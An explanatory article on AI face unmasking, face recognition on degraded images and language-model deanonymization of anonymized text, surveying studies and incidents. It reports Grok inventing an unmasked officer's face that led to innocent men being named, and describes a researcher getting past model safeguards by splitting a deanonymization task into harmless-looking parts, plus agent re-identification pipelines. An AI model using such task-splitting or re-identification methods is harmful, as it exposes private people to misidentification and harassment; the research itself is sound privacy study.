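The angles also deserve some caution. HonestFace uses ArcFace to read the reference photographs and as part of its training target, so measuring the results with ArcFace favors HonestFace. The angles come from sharp photographs that the researchers degraded artificially. For their new collection of more than 9,000 real pictures of celebrities, they report scores for image quality but none for identity. They also acknowledge that when the cues to identity are gone, many plausible faces fit, and the restored one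 differs from the person's true appearance.

*HDRFace* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) restores faces without reference photographs. One model makes a rough restoration, and a second draws the final face using detailed visual features extracted from both the rough version and the degraded input. On 3,000 artificially degraded celebrity portraits, the better of its two versions reached an average angle of 30.1°, compared with 35.7° for the method it builds on and 32.0° for the best of the other earlier methods. Some competing methods were closer to the original pixel by pixel but further from it in identity, so pixel accuracy and sharpness don't reliably show whether the face belongs to the right person.

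This is real progress, but the rough restoration comes from the same degraded picture, so it can't contain any fact about this particular person that the picture lacked. The extra stage makes better use of the surviving traces and of general knowledge about faces, which clearly improves the result when a fair amount survives.

Zirui Wang and colleagues analyzed cases where their program failed because little of the original face survived. The faces it produced looked realistic and had the right pose and general layout, but eye shapes were shifted, skin was too smooth, and beards, teeth or earrings differed from the true ones. They conclude that "no representation can uniquely recover details that are completely absent from the observation". They describe such failures as rare, although a request to unblur a deliberately hidden face is likely to be one of the hard cases. Their program also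 doesn't estimate how uncertain each region is, so an invented eye corner looks as reliable as a recovered one. They suggest generating several candidates and choosing or blending them. Showing the person asking all the candidates side by side might be more useful, because the differences would show which details the picture doesn't determine.

### Sharper faces and human viewers

Software can't add facts about a person to a blurred picture, but a restored face could still help people recognize someone if it made the surviving details easier to see. *Does Deep Learning-Based Super-Resolution Help Humans With Face Recognition?* (2022), a study from the University of Trieste and Amped Software, tested this idea.

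The researchers took clear photographs of 30 celebrities, including Angela Merkel and Tom Hanks, and shrank 14 of them to 20 by 20 pixels and the other 16 to 32 by 32. They then made two eightfold enlargements of each, one with plain interpolation and one with an AI program designed for that size. They asked 135 people, including students and police officers, to type each celebrity's name or leave the answer blank. Each person saw half the faces blurry from interpolation and half sharpened by AI, and nobody saw the same celebrity twice. The researchers dropped nine people whose answers were mostly jokes or blanks, which left 126.

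The sharpened faces looked much better, but overall they were not considerably easier to recognize, and in some cases the blurry version was easier. Of the 135 responses, 102 came from one of the two versions of the survey, and the programs are now more than four years old, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from newer tools. It does show that a program can make a face look much better while making it little or no easier to identify.

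It also shows that a blurry face can still be recognized, since most respondents named more than half of the celebrities. Menon and colleagues went too far when they wrote in PULSE's documentation that recognition from low-resolution images is impossible. Drawing an unknown face from 400 pixels is a different task from comparing those pixels with a face you already know, and the same distinction matters for software that matches degraded pictures against a database. Their documentation does establish that PULSE's output shows imaginary people and shouldn't be used to identify anyone.

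### The unmasking in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026, a masked officer of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. Videos of the shooting spread within hours. X users asked Grok to remove the officer's mask in images taken from the videos, and Grok produced pictures of a bare-faced man.

The videos had recorded the officer's eyes and part of his upper face. The model generated everything below that from what it had learned about men's faces in general. The pictures did not mark where the recorded part ended and the invented part began, and many people shared them as if they showed the officer.

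Some posts paired the invented face with a name, Steve Grove. It is unclear where the name came from, but it can't have come from a face that the image generator made up. At least two men suffered as a result. One was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, the state's largest newspaper, which had to announce that he had no connection with the shooting and described the rumour as part of a coordinated disinformation campaign. Another was Steven Grove, a gun shop owner in Springfield, Missouri, whose Facebook page came under attack. He didn't work for ICE or live in Minnesota.

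It's hard to know how much of this harm the picture caused, because a false name can spread without one. But the picture made the rumour look like the product of an investigation. Anyone who looked up a Steve Grove now had a face to compare him with, and could mistake a vague resemblance for confirmation. Courts face a related danger when someone offers AI-enhanced video as evidence.

Reporters soon identified the officer another way. Federal officials had said publicly that a car had dragged him during an operation the previous June, and court records of that incident contained his name, which was not Steve Grove. Other people could check each step of that inference, but they could check Grok's picture only for whether it looked like someone.

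Refusing to unmask the officer would mainly have protected strangers, and neither the requester nor the model could have predicted who they would be.

### Restoring a photograph that isn't there

In June 2026, Gangwar reported that ChatGPT and Gemini had returned images when nobody had attached a photograph. This is the extreme case of the arithmetic. With no photograph there were no equations, so p(x | y) reduces to p(x), and only the wording of the request could steer the result. A word such as "restore" suggests an old, damaged picture, which may be why some of the images were so eerie.

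Nobody had hidden anything in these cases, and the images exposed no one. A model could have avoided the mistake by telling the user that no photograph had arrived, which requires no judgement about privacy.

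## Can face recognition work on blurred, masked or degraded images?

Face recognition can often identify people in blurred, masked or degraded images, at least when the person is on a list of known candidates. The program doesn't have to restore a picture before comparing it with others, so it can sometimes match a face that no image generator could reconstruct accurately.

### How a program decides that two faces match

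A recognition network such as ArcFace, which the restoration tests above used, turns each face into a vector, typically a list of 512 numbers. Developers train it on many photographs of many people until pictures of the same person get similar vectors and pictures of different people don't. The single numbers have no simple meaning, such as the width of a nose. To compare two faces with vectors a and b, the program usually calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

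s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of the vector a. The score s is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

*AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Biometric Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) measured typical ArcFace similarity scores. Two clear photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, compared with 0.04 for two different people of the same gender and race and 0.15 for pairs of celebrity lookalikes.

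A score counts as a match only if it passes a threshold that someone has chosen. A threshold of 0.38, for example, would be 4.25 standard deviations above the average score for pairs of different people, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.08. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one pair of strangers in 100,000 would pass, as would about one pair of lookalikes in 190. A higher threshold lets through fewer pairs of strangers (false positives) but rejects more pairs of images of the same person (false negatives).

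Unlocking a phone takes one such comparison. A police search compares one image (the probe) with every face in a database (the gallery), so the program has many more chances to be wrong.

### Why a match needs less information than a portrait

Each bit of information halves the number of possible people, so identifying one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits (2³³ is about 8.6 billion), while identifying one among 530 takes about nine.

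Suppose a blurred face gives 12 bits of usable evidence about identity, which means a wrong person has a 1 in 4,096 chance of fitting it. About two million people worldwide would still fit, so an image generator that drew a fitting face would almost certainly draw the wrong one. But if the right person is on a list of 530 people, on average only about 0.13 of the others would fit, and the right person would usually stand out.

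*Privacy Blur* shows the same gap with handwritten digits, each reduced to 16 squares. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the digits before reading them with software, the software was right 23% of the time. A network trained directly on pixelated digits was right 84% of the time. For photographed house numbers, which are messier, the figures were 26% and 55%. The researchers didn't test recognition on faces, to avoid violating real people's privacy.

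An earlier paper, *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), did use faces. McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov pixelated about 66,000 photographs of 530 celebrities until each face was a 14-by-14 grid of grey squares. They trained a network on most of the pictures and tested it on ten others of each person. Its first guess was right 57.56% of the time, compared with 0.19% for random guessing. The same kind of network scored 75.49% on clear photographs, so pixelation lowered accuracy by only about 18 percentage points.

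The researchers also ran portraits of 40 people through YouTube's face-blurring tool. They couldn't identify the blurred faces by eye, but their network identified them correctly 57.75% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

These attackers had big advantages. They knew how the faces had been obscured, could make thousands of training examples with the same method, and had several photographs of everyone who might appear. The network could also only output names from its list, so it would have labelled a stranger as one of the celebrities. The abstract of *Evaluating Image Obfuscation under DL-Assisted Privacy Attacks* reports that attacks on blurred faces work better when the attacker has more background knowledge.

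Later researchers relaxed some of these conditions. *Fantômas* (2022) trained a network to undo several kinds of face anonymization and then ran ordinary recognition on the results, using images of 300 celebrities. Shuffling blocks of the image gave almost no protection. The other methods were partly reversible, and reversing them led to more correct identifications.

Blurring a face, like blacking out a name, protects much less against someone who already has a short list of candidates. A user who uploads a blurred face with photographs of six colleagues is asking for a comparison, and picking one person out of six takes less than three bits of information. Even if a chatbot truthfully replies that nobody can restore the face, the colleague could still be identifiable.

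### What a mask leaves visible

Face recognition programs can still compare the eyes, eyebrows and forehead when a mask covers the nose and mouth. In 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 89 programs from before the pandemic by digitally adding masks to border-crossing photographs. In one-to-one comparisons of photographs of the same person, the best programs failed to find a match about 0.3% of the time without masks and about 5% with them. Many otherwise competent programs failed on 20% to 50% of the masked comparisons. By the end of that year, newer programs made considerably fewer of these errors. A still from a shaky street video would be harder to match than any of these photographs.

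Cooper and Farid tested whether chatbots can remove a mask from a photograph accurately enough to identify the person. They cut away the lower half of 400 faces, asked image generators to complete them, and compared the results with the originals. The average similarity score was 0.34 for ChatGPT, 0.52 for Gemini, and 0.51 for Grok, which was tested on only 80 of the faces. ChatGPT and Gemini also removed real COVID masks from photographs of 91 US senators, and the results averaged 0.41 and 0.38 against the senators' official portraits. These averages are all well below the 0.71 for two real photographs of the same person, and Cooper and Farid conclude that such images aren't suitable for identification.

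The conclusion seems right, but the scores don't show that the generated faces were useless. They scored far higher than strangers' faces, and many would pass a threshold of 0.38. But the upper half of each face came from a real photograph, and in the test with 400 faces it was the same photograph used for the comparison. Cooper and Farid don't report how the upper halves scored on their own, so the generated lower halves may have raised the scores, lowered them or made no difference.

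When they used ChatGPT to unmask one senator 100 times, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. The photograph was the same each time, so random variation in the image generator could determine whether the unmasked face matched the senator's portrait.

### What happens with poor police images

Police often start a face recognition search from a dark or blurry still. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) simulated such images using artificial faces, which they could degrade by exact amounts. They varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution, one at a time. In each round, they searched for 167 degraded faces in a gallery of 167 clear ones, but only 83 of the 167 people they were searching for were in the gallery. They ran 256 rounds with ArcFace at a fixed threshold and counted every face that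 passed it as a match.

False negatives rose as image quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives mostly fell, and were most common near the original quality. A badly degraded face tends to look less like everyone in the gallery, so fewer wrong matches pass the threshold. But low contrast and excessive brightness could produce many false positives. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest false negative rate. Errors were more common for women and Black people, and most common for Black women. According to the paper's discussion section, both kinds of error increase with degradation, but its results for false positives contradict this.

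At a fixed threshold, a program searching with a bad picture usually misses the right person. This protects innocent people only if the investigator accepts an empty list of matches. An investigator who lowers the threshold, or has the program return the 20 closest faces whatever their scores, will get strangers' faces.

The test was easier than police work in one important way, because each probe was an altered version of a picture in the gallery, whereas police may be comparing a camera still with a licence photograph taken years earlier.

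### Does enhancing the picture first help?

People altered probe images before AI could do it. Cuellar and colleagues mention a police officer who copied facial features from sharp photographs, pasted them onto a suspect's poor-quality image, and ran a face recognition search with the result.

Redrawing a blurry face as a sharp one may help a recognition network use the evidence that survives in the image, because these networks learn mainly from clear pictures. But an image generator can't add facts about the person, and the details it invents also affect the vector.

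Justin Norman and Hany Farid, of the University of California, Berkeley, have repeatedly tested face recognition on degraded images. In *An Investigation into the Impact of AI-Powered Image Enhancement* (2024), they examined programs that remove blur or increase resolution. In a later summary, they said that applying these programs indiscriminately hadn't improved recognition.

Norman and Farid's next study, *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025), looked at programs that turn a face towards the camera. They built lineups of six faces. One showed the same person as a separate query photograph, and the other five were the most similar faces they could find. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

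| Treatment of the lineup | ArcFace correct | FaceNet correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 76.9% |
| CFR-GAN, which redraws the face from the front | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| NextFace, which builds a 3D model | 43.4% | 25.0% |
| NextFace, then CodeFormer to sharpen the features | 56.6% | 46.4% |

Norman and Farid got better results by treating only difficult cases. They trained a separate program to predict which lineups would fail, and applied CFR-GAN and CodeFormer to those. Of the 3,178 lineups correctly predicted to fail, 221 (7.0%) became correct matches. Of the 292 wrongly predicted to fail, 31 became incorrect. The net gain was 190 in a test set of 48,965 lineups, or about 0.4 percentage points. They call the improvement meaningful, but it is small compared with the losses in the table. They also altered the faces in the lineup rather than the query image, whereas an investigator with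 one bad still would alter the query.

The losses can affect real searches too. NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026) describes a search with a security-camera image that returned the right man's mugshot with a low score. After AI enhancement, the search no longer returned him. The document also warns that enhancement can give high scores to the wrong people, and tells examiners to judge every candidate against the original image.

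Other researchers report large gains. In *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement Under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition*, a study with Dubai Police, Ugail, Alawar and colleagues (2025) found that enhancing single images raised accuracy from 29.1% to 84.5%. They describe a test with 3,000 people, but every percentage they give for a particular kind of damage is a multiple of 1/21, such as 4.8%, 9.5% and 90.5%. That would be expected with 21 pictures per category, but it would be a strange coincidence with 3,000. They also tested only one recognition system, using good photographs that they had artificially degraded with one kind of damage at a time.

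Combining several images gives more credible results, because each extra image can contain new evidence. In *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models*, dos Santos, Laroca and colleagues (2026) merged the vectors of several poor pictures of one person and used the result to guide the restoration of another picture of that person. Averaging n pictures with independent errors shrinks the typical error by a factor of √n. But neighbouring video frames share much of the same blur, so the gain from combining them is smaller.

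With a gallery of 500 celebrities, the closest match was the right person 11.8% of the time for the unrestored pictures, 59.6% after this treatment, and 45.6% after the best method that used only one picture. With 90 people from a surveillance collection, the figures were 31.1%, 52.2% and 47.1%, in the same order. Another single-picture method, GFPGAN, reduced accuracy on the surveillance pictures to 17.8%.

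Hwang, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Collaborative Feature Aggregation for Face Super-Resolution and Robust Re-Identification*, also found that a second picture helped. Their program restored faces from images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the results had an average similarity to the true face of 0.674 with one input image and 0.792 with two. They compared each restoration with the sharp original of the same picture, which is an easier test than matching it to a different photograph.

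These findings conflict less than they seem to. The faces Norman and Farid tested were mostly recognizable already, so enhancement could damage them more than it could improve them. The pictures dos Santos and colleagues used were so small that recognition usually failed without restoration. But their method needs several pictures that the user already knows show the same person, so it could work on a video but not on a single blurred photograph. Both 2026 teams also scored their restorations with the same recognition network that guided them, which probably inflates their results.

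### Why a large search returns the wrong people

None of these galleries had more than 500 people, and police databases can hold millions. Suppose a gallery has one million faces and the false match rate is one in 100,000. The expected number of wrong candidates is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

The search returns about ten innocent people whether or not the right person is in the gallery. If he is there and the program finds him, the list grows only to about 11, so it looks much the same either way. A search for someone who isn't in the gallery would return an empty list only about once in 22,000 tries, assuming that false matches are independent.

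Suppose half the people police search for are in the gallery, and the program finds 80% of those. Each search returns, on average, 0.4 correct matches and ten wrong ones, so about one candidate in 26 is the person police want. A stricter threshold would remove most of the wrong candidates, but with a blurry probe it would often remove the right one too.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. State police had compared a blurry still from the shop's camera with about 49 million photographs, and his old driving-licence picture ranked ninth among the matches. Detroit police then put that picture in a photo lineup, and a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video picked him out. Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft, spent about 30 hours in custody.

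If a system makes one false match per 100,000 comparisons, searching a gallery of 49 million images would produce about 490 wrong candidates. The lineup was a poor check on the search because the search had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the still, and the contractor was judging that same resemblance.

Cuellar and colleagues report that the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, has counted at least seven confirmed misidentifications through face recognition. Six of the people wrongly accused were Black. Cuellar and colleagues also cite a news investigation that found officers treating unverified results as certain, in one case as a "100% match".

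An invented face can also produce a list like this. A clear picture of a person who does not exist would still be expected to match about ten people in a gallery of a million. Cooper and Farid write that someone ran a reverse image search on Grok's picture of the Minneapolis officer, which led to the newspaper publisher Steve Grove. Other accounts do not settle where the name came from. If Cooper and Farid are right, the search found a man who resembled a face that Grok had partly made up.

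## How well can language models name the person behind anonymized text?

What people write or say can identify them even when no name appears, as when someone mentions being the only radiologist at a particular hospital. A language model with web search may be able to find such a person, and its chances depend largely on how much other public material describes them.

### Re-identification before language models

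In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that 87% of people in the United States had a unique combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex. This is less surprising given that about 30,000 ZIP codes, 29,000 possible birth dates and two sexes give 1.7 billion combinations, several for every resident. If a hospital deletes its patients' names but keeps those three details, someone with a list of local voters can still identify many of them.

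In 2006 Netflix released film ratings from about half a million subscribers, with numbers in place of names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a few ratings could link a subscriber to a public profile on the film site IMDb. Their method gives more weight to films that few people have rated. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) adapts it as a baseline. In this version, a film that c people have rated has a weight of 1/log(1 + c), so a film with 20 ratings counts about three times as much as one with 20,000.

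Both attacks needed data organized in columns, which a forum account doesn't provide. An investigator could still read someone's posts and follow up the clues, but this took hours of skilled work and was rarely worth the effort. Language models can do much of that work cheaply. They can also help match data that is already in columns. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents matched 79.2% of people in the Netflix task with the fewest clues, compared with 56.0% for classical matching.

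### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

Lermen and colleagues divide re-identification into four stages. In the first, a language model reads everything an account has posted and extracts details that might distinguish the writer. Their invented example is a paediatric nurse in a small Canadian city who keeps pythons and plays the mandolin. Each added detail reduces the number of people who fit the description. If each of three unrelated traits fits one person in 500, all three together fit one in 125 million.

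In the second stage, a model turns each summary into a list of numbers, much as ArcFace does with a face, and a program searches for the candidates whose lists are closest to the anonymous author's. In a test on Reddit accounts, the right candidate ranked first about 60% of the time and in the top 15 about 80% of the time.

In the third stage, a language model reads summaries of the shortlisted candidates and picks one or none. Reading the summaries can reveal a contradiction that a similarity score misses, such as two otherwise matching careers that began ten years apart. In the main test, a stronger model then checked the chosen pair.

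The last stage, calibration, determines whether the program names anyone. The model gives each match a confidence score, and the attacker sets the minimum score for naming someone, as in face recognition. Raising this threshold improves precision (the share of names given that are right) but usually lowers recall (the share of all targets named correctly).

Lermen and colleagues tested the stages by trying to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, from a pool of about 89,000 accounts. At 99% precision, the Netflix-style method found 0.1% of the matches and search alone found 4.4%. Adding the reasoning stage to search raised this to 45.1%. At 90% precision the gain was smaller, from 26.3% to 54.2%, so reasoning helped more when the attacker could tolerate fewer mistakes.

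### How hard were the targets?

In a separate test, an agent searched the live web for the real names of Hacker News users, working from summaries of their posts. The researchers chose 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so they could check the answers. A model first summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and usernames. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, a precision of 90%, and mostly gave no name for the rest. The test cost $1 to $4 per profile.

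These users were unusually easy to identify. They had publicly tied their accounts to their real names, so they had little reason to be careful about what they posted. The edited summaries also kept institutions, local businesses and the names of colleagues. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. When they tried 36 Reddit users who mostly wrote general posts about software careers, the agent named only nine (25%). For ethical reasons they didn't attack any truly pseudonymous accounts on either site, so their figures don't measure how well the method works on people who are trying to hide.

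They partly avoided this bias by splitting the histories of ordinary Reddit users into two halves, a year apart, and having the program match them. It found 67% of the matches among 10,000 candidates at 90% precision. But two halves of one account probably resemble each other more than a person's main account resembles a secret one.

People who write more are also easier to identify. In another test, the program had to match Reddit users across different communities using only the films they discussed. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

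### When the person isn't in the database

Most of these tests guaranteed that the right answer was somewhere among the candidates. Outside a test, the person may not be there, and any name the program gives is then wrong. Lermen and colleagues express the effect on precision as

Precision(π) = π · TPR / (π · TPR + π · FMR + (1 − π) · FPIR)

Here π is the share of targets who are in the database. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of those people the program names correctly, and FMR, the false match rate, is the share it names as someone else. FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of targets not in the database to whom it gives any name. The top of the fraction counts correct names, and the bottom counts all the names the program gives.

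Suppose, with invented rates, that TPR is 45%, FMR is 0.5% and FPIR is 1%. The table shows what would happen with 20,000 targets.

| | Half are in the database | One in 100 is in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Targets in the database | 10,000 | 200 |
| Correct names | 4,500 | 90 |
| Wrong names for people in the database | 50 | 1 |
| Wrong names for people not in it | 100 | 198 |
| Precision | 97% | 31% |

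The program is equally good in both columns, but in the second it names the wrong person more than twice as often as the right one. Face searches have the same problem when the suspect isn't among the photos being searched. Someone who asks a chatbot who wrote an anonymous review rarely knows whether the writer appears anywhere the chatbot can search, so they can't tell which column applies to their request.

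An attacker can compensate by raising the threshold. Lermen and colleagues report that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their program could keep 90% precision and still find at least 9% of the matches. By the formula, the program could then wrongly name no more than about one in a million people without a match. They tested 5,000 such people, far too few to measure a rate that low.

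### Redacted interviews with scientists

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 scientists. The company had redacted some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 interviews in which scientists seemed to be describing published work and had an agent search for the publications. The agent returned seven matches with high confidence. After comparing the interviews with the publications, Li accepted six. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

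Lermen and colleagues later ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It proposed names for 11, and the team judged nine of them correct. The other two didn't match everything in the transcripts.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check these results against a list of names. Li looked for agreement on methods, timelines, results and team make-up, which is good evidence, but no interviewee confirmed a match. Finding the right paper may also leave several possible people, because a paper, unlike a thesis, often has more than one author.

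Li also co-wrote two later papers that searched all 1,250 interviews. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, ran the search up to four times on each promising interview and kept a match if the same person came up at least three times. This left 43 people. Repetition removes random errors but not mistakes the model makes every time. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, relied on expert review instead and counted 53, including cases where the evidence pointed to a small group. The difference gives some idea of how much the count depends on the method of checking.

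When Li reported the first results, Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the interviewer's script for the general workforce included a promise that nothing people shared would be "personally attributed" to them. A participant could reasonably have taken that to mean they would stay anonymous.

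Li got past the models' safeguards by splitting the task into parts that each looked harmless. A model given only one part may be unable to infer the purpose of the whole task. Lermen and colleagues didn't split the interview task, and their agent refused or gave no name for 22 of the 33 scientists. Lermen and colleagues are still pessimistic about blocking such attacks, because the stages of an attack resemble ordinary summarizing, searching and ranking.

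### A test with known answers

Wen and Li built AgentDoxx, a test that avoids the verification problem by using people whose identities are already known. They chose 822 people who had taken questions from the public on Reddit under their own names, and collected facts from web pages those people had linked to. A model then used some of these facts to write an invented interview with each person about using AI at work. The researchers removed all personal names and other direct identifiers, such as the title of a book the speaker had written. When 30 evaluators tried to tell these interviews from real ones in Anthropic's collection, they were right 49.3% of the time, about the same as guessing.

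The researchers tested nine models in 15 configurations, which differed in how much the model reasoned and whether it could search the web. They told each model to identify the interviewee, and they filtered out search results from the Reddit forum where they had found the people. The five best configurations, which used GPT-5.6 Terra, two Gemini models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, had accuracies from 47.0% to 48.3%. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash have open weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without a company's safeguards.

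The scoring behind these figures was somewhat lenient. A model could suggest several people, and its answer counted as correct if any of them was right. The marking program also accepted similar spellings, and its threshold was loose enough for "John Stone" to pass as "John Smith". Such cases were probably rare, but each would raise the score.

The targets were also more public than most people. More than half were journalists, filmmakers, company founders, professors or actors, and Wen and Li warn against treating the results as the risk to the general population. Counting only confident answers, the models identified 51% of professors on average but 6% of actors. Wen and Li suggest that professors are easier to identify because their university, research topic and publications together point to one person, while actors share each credit with a whole cast.

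### Search, memory and wrong names

With search switched off, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still identified between 15% and 28% of the interviewees, presumably because their training data included material about those people.

Even when the models could search, they identified some people from memory. In 22.4% of the interviews, Kimi K3 named the person correctly and had used the name in a query before it appeared in any search result. In another 19.1%, the name appeared in the results first. When Wen and Li reran both groups without search, the model still named the person correctly in 81% of the first group, but in only 25% of the second. Removing a web page therefore gives less protection to someone the model can identify without searching.

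For everyone else, the main difficulty was finding the right page. When the correct name appeared in the search results, the models gave it 91.2% of the time, but even the best configuration retrieved the name in only 53.3% of interviews.

The models also named many people who had nothing to do with the interviews. Among six of the strongest configurations, only 18% to 45% of the suggested names were right. Counting only the names that a model marked as high or very high confidence raised this to between 89% and 97%. But the reliability of each label varied with the model and with whether it could use search. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 97% of the "very high" names were right, compared with only 44% of the "high" ones. For DeepSeek-V4 Flash, 99% of the "very high" names were right with search and 55% without it. A user who sees one confident answer can't tell how reliable the label is unless someone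 has tested that model under the same conditions.

### Why court rulings have held up better

By contrast, language models identified only one person when Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, tested them on 7,673 anonymized rulings of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. Two small models trained on Swiss legal texts both identified that person, and the other models identified nobody. The court, which knew the real names, helped check the guesses.

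The test on rulings doesn't show that stronger models were incapable of naming the people in them. The researchers gave GPT-4 only 50 of the rulings, and it kept answering that the person wasn't in the text. They think this may reflect OpenAI's privacy training. None of the models in this test could search the web. When given the openings of Wikipedia biographies with the names masked, GPT-4 got at least part of the name right within five guesses 71% of the time.

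Nyffenegger and colleagues also took seven rulings in which they had already identified the person and collected about 1,700 news articles, some relevant and some not. A program picked out the most relevant passages for each ruling. Given these passages, GPT-4 identified five of the seven people, though it gave a full name for only one. The researchers warned that the risk would grow as models gained better access to outside information.

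Models have since gained that access, but nobody seems to have repeated the Swiss test with an agent that can search the web. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cites the Swiss study for the view that the current risk is low in well-anonymized rulings. This is no longer very reassuring for cases that the press covered, because a search agent can now collect the news articles that the researchers had to collect themselves.

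Many litigants never appear in the press. *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* (Evert, 2025) describes an experiment in which six people tried to deanonymize ten German district-court rulings, chosen because they contained many revealing details. They had 35 minutes for each ruling and identified no private individual. They worked out an insurance company from the format of a case reference and a city from its rent index. They also produced many false matches, including a press report of a similar accident exactly one month before or after the real one. A few attempts succeeded on 17 more prominent cases from higher courts, mostly because of press coverage.

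An AI agent could search faster than these people and perhaps notice more, but it can't find information that was never published. A scientist who describes her project to an interviewer has usually published the same details under her own name, but a tenant in a dispute over a broken boiler probably hasn't.

### What changing the text can achieve

Wen and Li tried several ways of protecting 143 of their interviews, using 12 of the configurations as attackers. Each of these interviews had been solved by at least one configuration before it was protected, so the attackers' success rates start high.

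| Treatment | Average accuracy of the attackers |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names with Microsoft's Presidio | 62.0% |
| Masking names, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Redacting passages that a trained model flagged | 35.1% |
| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 34.2% |

Masking did little because the researchers had already removed most direct identifiers, and Presidio looks for things like names and places. It can miss a job title, a project and a span of years that together describe one person. Kimi K3 still identified 85.3% of the people after masking. Wen and Li also give 85.3% as the share that at least one attacker identified, but that share is probably higher, since the two figures can match only if no other attacker identified anyone Kimi K3 missed.

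The trained model did better because it had learned from earlier attacks which passages revealed people's identities. Redacting those passages removed 2.64% of the characters, compared with 0.42% for Presidio.

False details kept every attacker from identifying the interviewee in 44 of the 143 interviews. In some of the others, the models treated a detail that didn't fit as a transcription error and still gave the right name. Adding false details also makes the text less accurate, which may be unacceptable in an interview that researchers want to study.

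Li, Wen and Li looked for a better compromise between privacy and usefulness. Their program, AURA, first uses a model with web search to list details that might identify the person behind the text. It then rewrites the text until another check can no longer infer those details, and records which passages had to change. Finally, it generates several replacements for those passages and chooses the version that reveals the least. If versions tie, it chooses the one that preserves the most information.

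They tested AURA and other methods on the 53 real interviews from Anthropic's collection. The table gives results for GPT-5.4-mini, which was on average the most successful of their three attackers. The last column shows how many links another model could still recover between a person's background and their statements.

| Method | People identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names with Presidio | 40 | 95.6% |
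| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, minimal instructions | 18 | 87.0% |
| An earlier program that rewrites repeatedly | 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, best version for information kept | 7 | 76.1% |
| Differential privacy, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |
| Differential privacy, loosest setting | 10 | 59.3% |

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much the output can depend on any one piece of the original, here a single word. The program achieves this by replacing words partly at random. At the strictest setting, nobody was identifiable, but the text was useless for the researchers' purposes.

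AURA's advantage seems to come largely from tailoring the list of risky details to each person. A version with a fixed list of eight attributes, such as age and occupation, left 12 people identifiable instead of seven. Li and colleagues don't claim that AURA would withstand future models, and the models they used as attackers were weaker than some available in late 2026. A published transcript stays public after better models arrive, and new publications can make it easier to match to a person.

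Simpler methods may be enough for some other kinds of text. Maier (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, reports that pseudonymizing hospital notes has become "very safe" if enough different programs look for identifying details. He is summarizing his own team's study, which combined up to 15 such programs. The result is plausible partly because an agent can't find most patients' medical details in public sources.

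### Telling the model not to identify anyone

Wen and Li also tested the models on the unchanged interviews after instructing them not to identify anyone or help others do so. They put this instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a bigger drop than from any change to the text.

The results varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro both fell to 0%, but GPT-5 Mini at its lowest effort fell only from 61.5% to 58.0%, and Llama 4 Maverick rose from 42.7% to 47.6%. The instruction also protects people only if whoever runs the model includes it, and someone running an open-weight model to expose a person would leave it out.

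A model may also find a name and withhold it. In 989 of the 1,716 attempts under the privacy instruction, the model named nobody, but in 37% of those 989 the right name had appeared in its search results. One model ran eight searches, two of them containing the person's real name, retrieved eight pages about that person and then returned an empty answer. Its queries had still sent the name to an outside search service, and anyone who could read the search log would see it.

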